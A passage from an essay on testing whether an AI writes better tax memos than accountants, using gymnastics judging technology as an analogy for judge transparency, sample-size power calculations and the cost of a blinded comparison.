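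According to *Fujitsu video analysis at Worlds* (2019), officials at the 2019 world championships could consult the system only to settle inquiries and blocked scores on the pommel horse, rings and vault. Fujitsu (2023) announced the system's official introduction on all ten men's and women's apparatus at the 2023 championships. Life.ru reports that judges at the October 2026 championships in Rotterdam had access to the system's analysis on all ten for the first time. These last two accounts are hard to reconcile, unless the change in 2026 was in who could consult the system.

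People still decided the final scores in Rotterdam. The federation's president, Morinari Watanabe, wants the system to eventually do all the scoring, with judges stepping in only for disputes. He hopes to use it at the 2028 Olympics, but the Olympic committee's contract with the timing company Omega kept the system out of the Tokyo and Paris Games and runs until 2032.

The system's use in Rotterdam was controversial. Rick McCharles, a coach who supports the experiment, says in *Worlds 2026 Rotterdam Fujitsu Judging Support System Webinar Summary* (2026) that the software can't analyse curved lines of the body. He assumes it led to harsher rulings on straight and piked (bent at the hips) positions, some of which had received full credit only weeks earlier. Hardy Fink, a veteran judge who attended, has sent the federation a long list of concerns, according to *A Cautionary Look at the Fujitsu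 Judging Support System* (2026).

These complaints don't show that the measurements were wrong. Human judges may have been too lenient for years. If so, the system applied the written rules correctly, and the gymnasts are objecting to a change of standard without warning. We would need an error rate, such as how often the software puts a leg on the wrong side of the 30° line, to know which explanation is right. Allen, Fenton and Parry interviewed coaches, judges and gymnasts about the system for *Computerised gymnastics judging scoring system implementation*, and noted that very little literature evaluated it.

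For the tax memos, software could check that every cited section of the tax code exists, that the sums add up and that the deadlines are right. It should check the AI's and the accountants' memos the same way. If the firm adds a stricter check for next year's model, it should also run it on the old memos. Otherwise the new model may look worse only because the check was stricter.

### Publish every judge's marks

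In March 2026, a rhythmic gymnastics World Cup in Bulgaria displayed each judge's marks in real time, according to FrancsJeux's *A system tested for greater transparency in grades* (2026). The firm should wait until the last judge has finished before publishing any judgments, so that no judge can be influenced by a colleague's. It can then publish a table with a row for each comparison, giving the task, the judge's code number, the order of the memos, the choice and the errors marked. The table should also show which rows were repeats or contained planted errors.

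With that table, an outsider can count ties differently, leave out a judge, or check whether judges favored the second memo. Such checks were much harder in figure skating during the years when the sport hid which judge gave which mark. The client files have to stay confidential, but an independent auditor could read them.

The plan should also state when a judge will be replaced. In gymnastics, a judge who receives a second warning can be removed from the competition, and sanctions for poor or biased judging apply whether or not it was intentional. The testers don't need to work out a judge's motives either. They must decide whether to replace a judge before they learn which memos the AI wrote, because a developer could otherwise drop the judges who preferred the accountants' memos. Publishing the result with and without the replaced judges would remove most of the suspicion that this had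 happened.

### How many tasks?

Suppose the AI would really win 60% of comparisons. The firm wants an 80% chance of detecting that it is better than 50% (the test's power). It also wants no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference if the two sides are level. With one judge per task and no ties, the number of tasks for a true win rate of *p* is

tasks = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5)]²

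The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Detecting a win rate of 60% takes about 194 tasks. Detecting 55% takes about 782, because halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed. With only 50 tasks, the AI's true win rate would have to be about 69% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting its lead.

GDPval's 220 public tasks are enough to detect a 60% win rate overall, but each occupation has only five. Even if an AI won all five with one judge per task, the result wouldn't be significant at the 5% level, because an AI evenly matched with people would have a 1 in 16 chance of winning or losing all five.

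The tasks also need to be independent. If ten accountants write all 194 memos, the result depends heavily on how good those ten are. If each accountant could write at most five, the firm would need at least 39 accountants for the first set and at least 39 others for the second.

Extra judges can't make up for too few tasks, because judges who read the same two memos tend to agree. The formula for a panel's error applies here as well. If *r* is the correlation between two judges' choices and *m* is the number of judges per task, then

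tasks needed = 194 × [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*m*]

When the two sides are nearly level and judges agree 71% of the time, roughly as in GDPval, *r* is about 0.42 (2 × 0.71 − 1). The last column below assumes that each accountant spends four hours on a memo and each judge spends an hour on each of the two comparisons per task.

| Judges per task | Tasks needed | Comparisons of AI with accountant | Hours of writing and judging |
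|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | 194 | 1,940 |
| 2 | 138 | 276 | 1,656 |
| 3 | 119 | 357 | 1,666 |
| 9 | 94 | 846 | 2,444 |

The firm would need 82 tasks even with unlimited judges. Adding a second judge is worthwhile because memos take so long to write, but adding a third saves no more time.

### Is it worth the cost?

A test with two judges per task takes around 2,000 hours in total, including the exam, planted errors, repeats and outside checks. Judging a single model in GDPval took about as many hours. At $100 an hour, the test would cost $200,000. A large firm that spends $2 million a year on 5,000 memos might reasonably pay for it. A small firm that spends $40,000 a year on 100 memos would do better to share the cost with other firms or leave the test to a professional body.

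The more serious objection is that the result may be out of date before anyone can use it. A five-month test of GPT-5.5 that began in late April 2026 would have ended after two newer flagship models, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, had gone on sale.

The firm can reuse the accountants' memos to test a new model. This takes only 276 more hours of judging, plus a few repeats of the old comparisons to check whether the judges have become stricter. The memos stay usable until the tax law changes, which for some questions could be the following year. If an old model beat the accountants, its successor probably does too, though that deserves a quick check. The firm knows much less about a new model if the old one lost.

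A firm with $20,000 could still run a useful test by taking 194 memos from its own files as the human baseline. They cost nothing, and accountants wrote them under normal working conditions. The AI must get only the information that the accountant had at the time, and the firm should leave out questions on which the law has since changed. One judge per task takes 194 hours. I would keep four steps from the full protocol:

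1. Write down the claim, the population of accountants and the rule for ties. This takes an afternoon and prevents the testers from choosing the question after they have seen the answer.
2. Remove the names, shuffle the memos and have judges work alone. A short program can do the shuffling, and none of this adds to the judges' hours.
3. Plant about 20 errors, divided equally between the two sides. That costs about 20 hours of judging and a little editing, and it can reveal a blind spot that the whole panel shares. With so few, the testers can tell a panel that misses most errors from one that catches nearly all of them, but not much more.
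4. Publish every judge's marks. This costs almost nothing, and other people can then do the analyses that the firm couldn't afford.

Hiring the second accountant is the most expensive step, taking half of the 1,656 hours. A firm that can't afford it could hire a second accountant for only 30 of the questions, which would reveal a gross unfairness in the procedure but not a subtle one. If there is money for only one more step, checking the 40 numerical answers is the better choice, because it takes about 80 hours and the client who moved to Texas mostly wants to know how much she owes.
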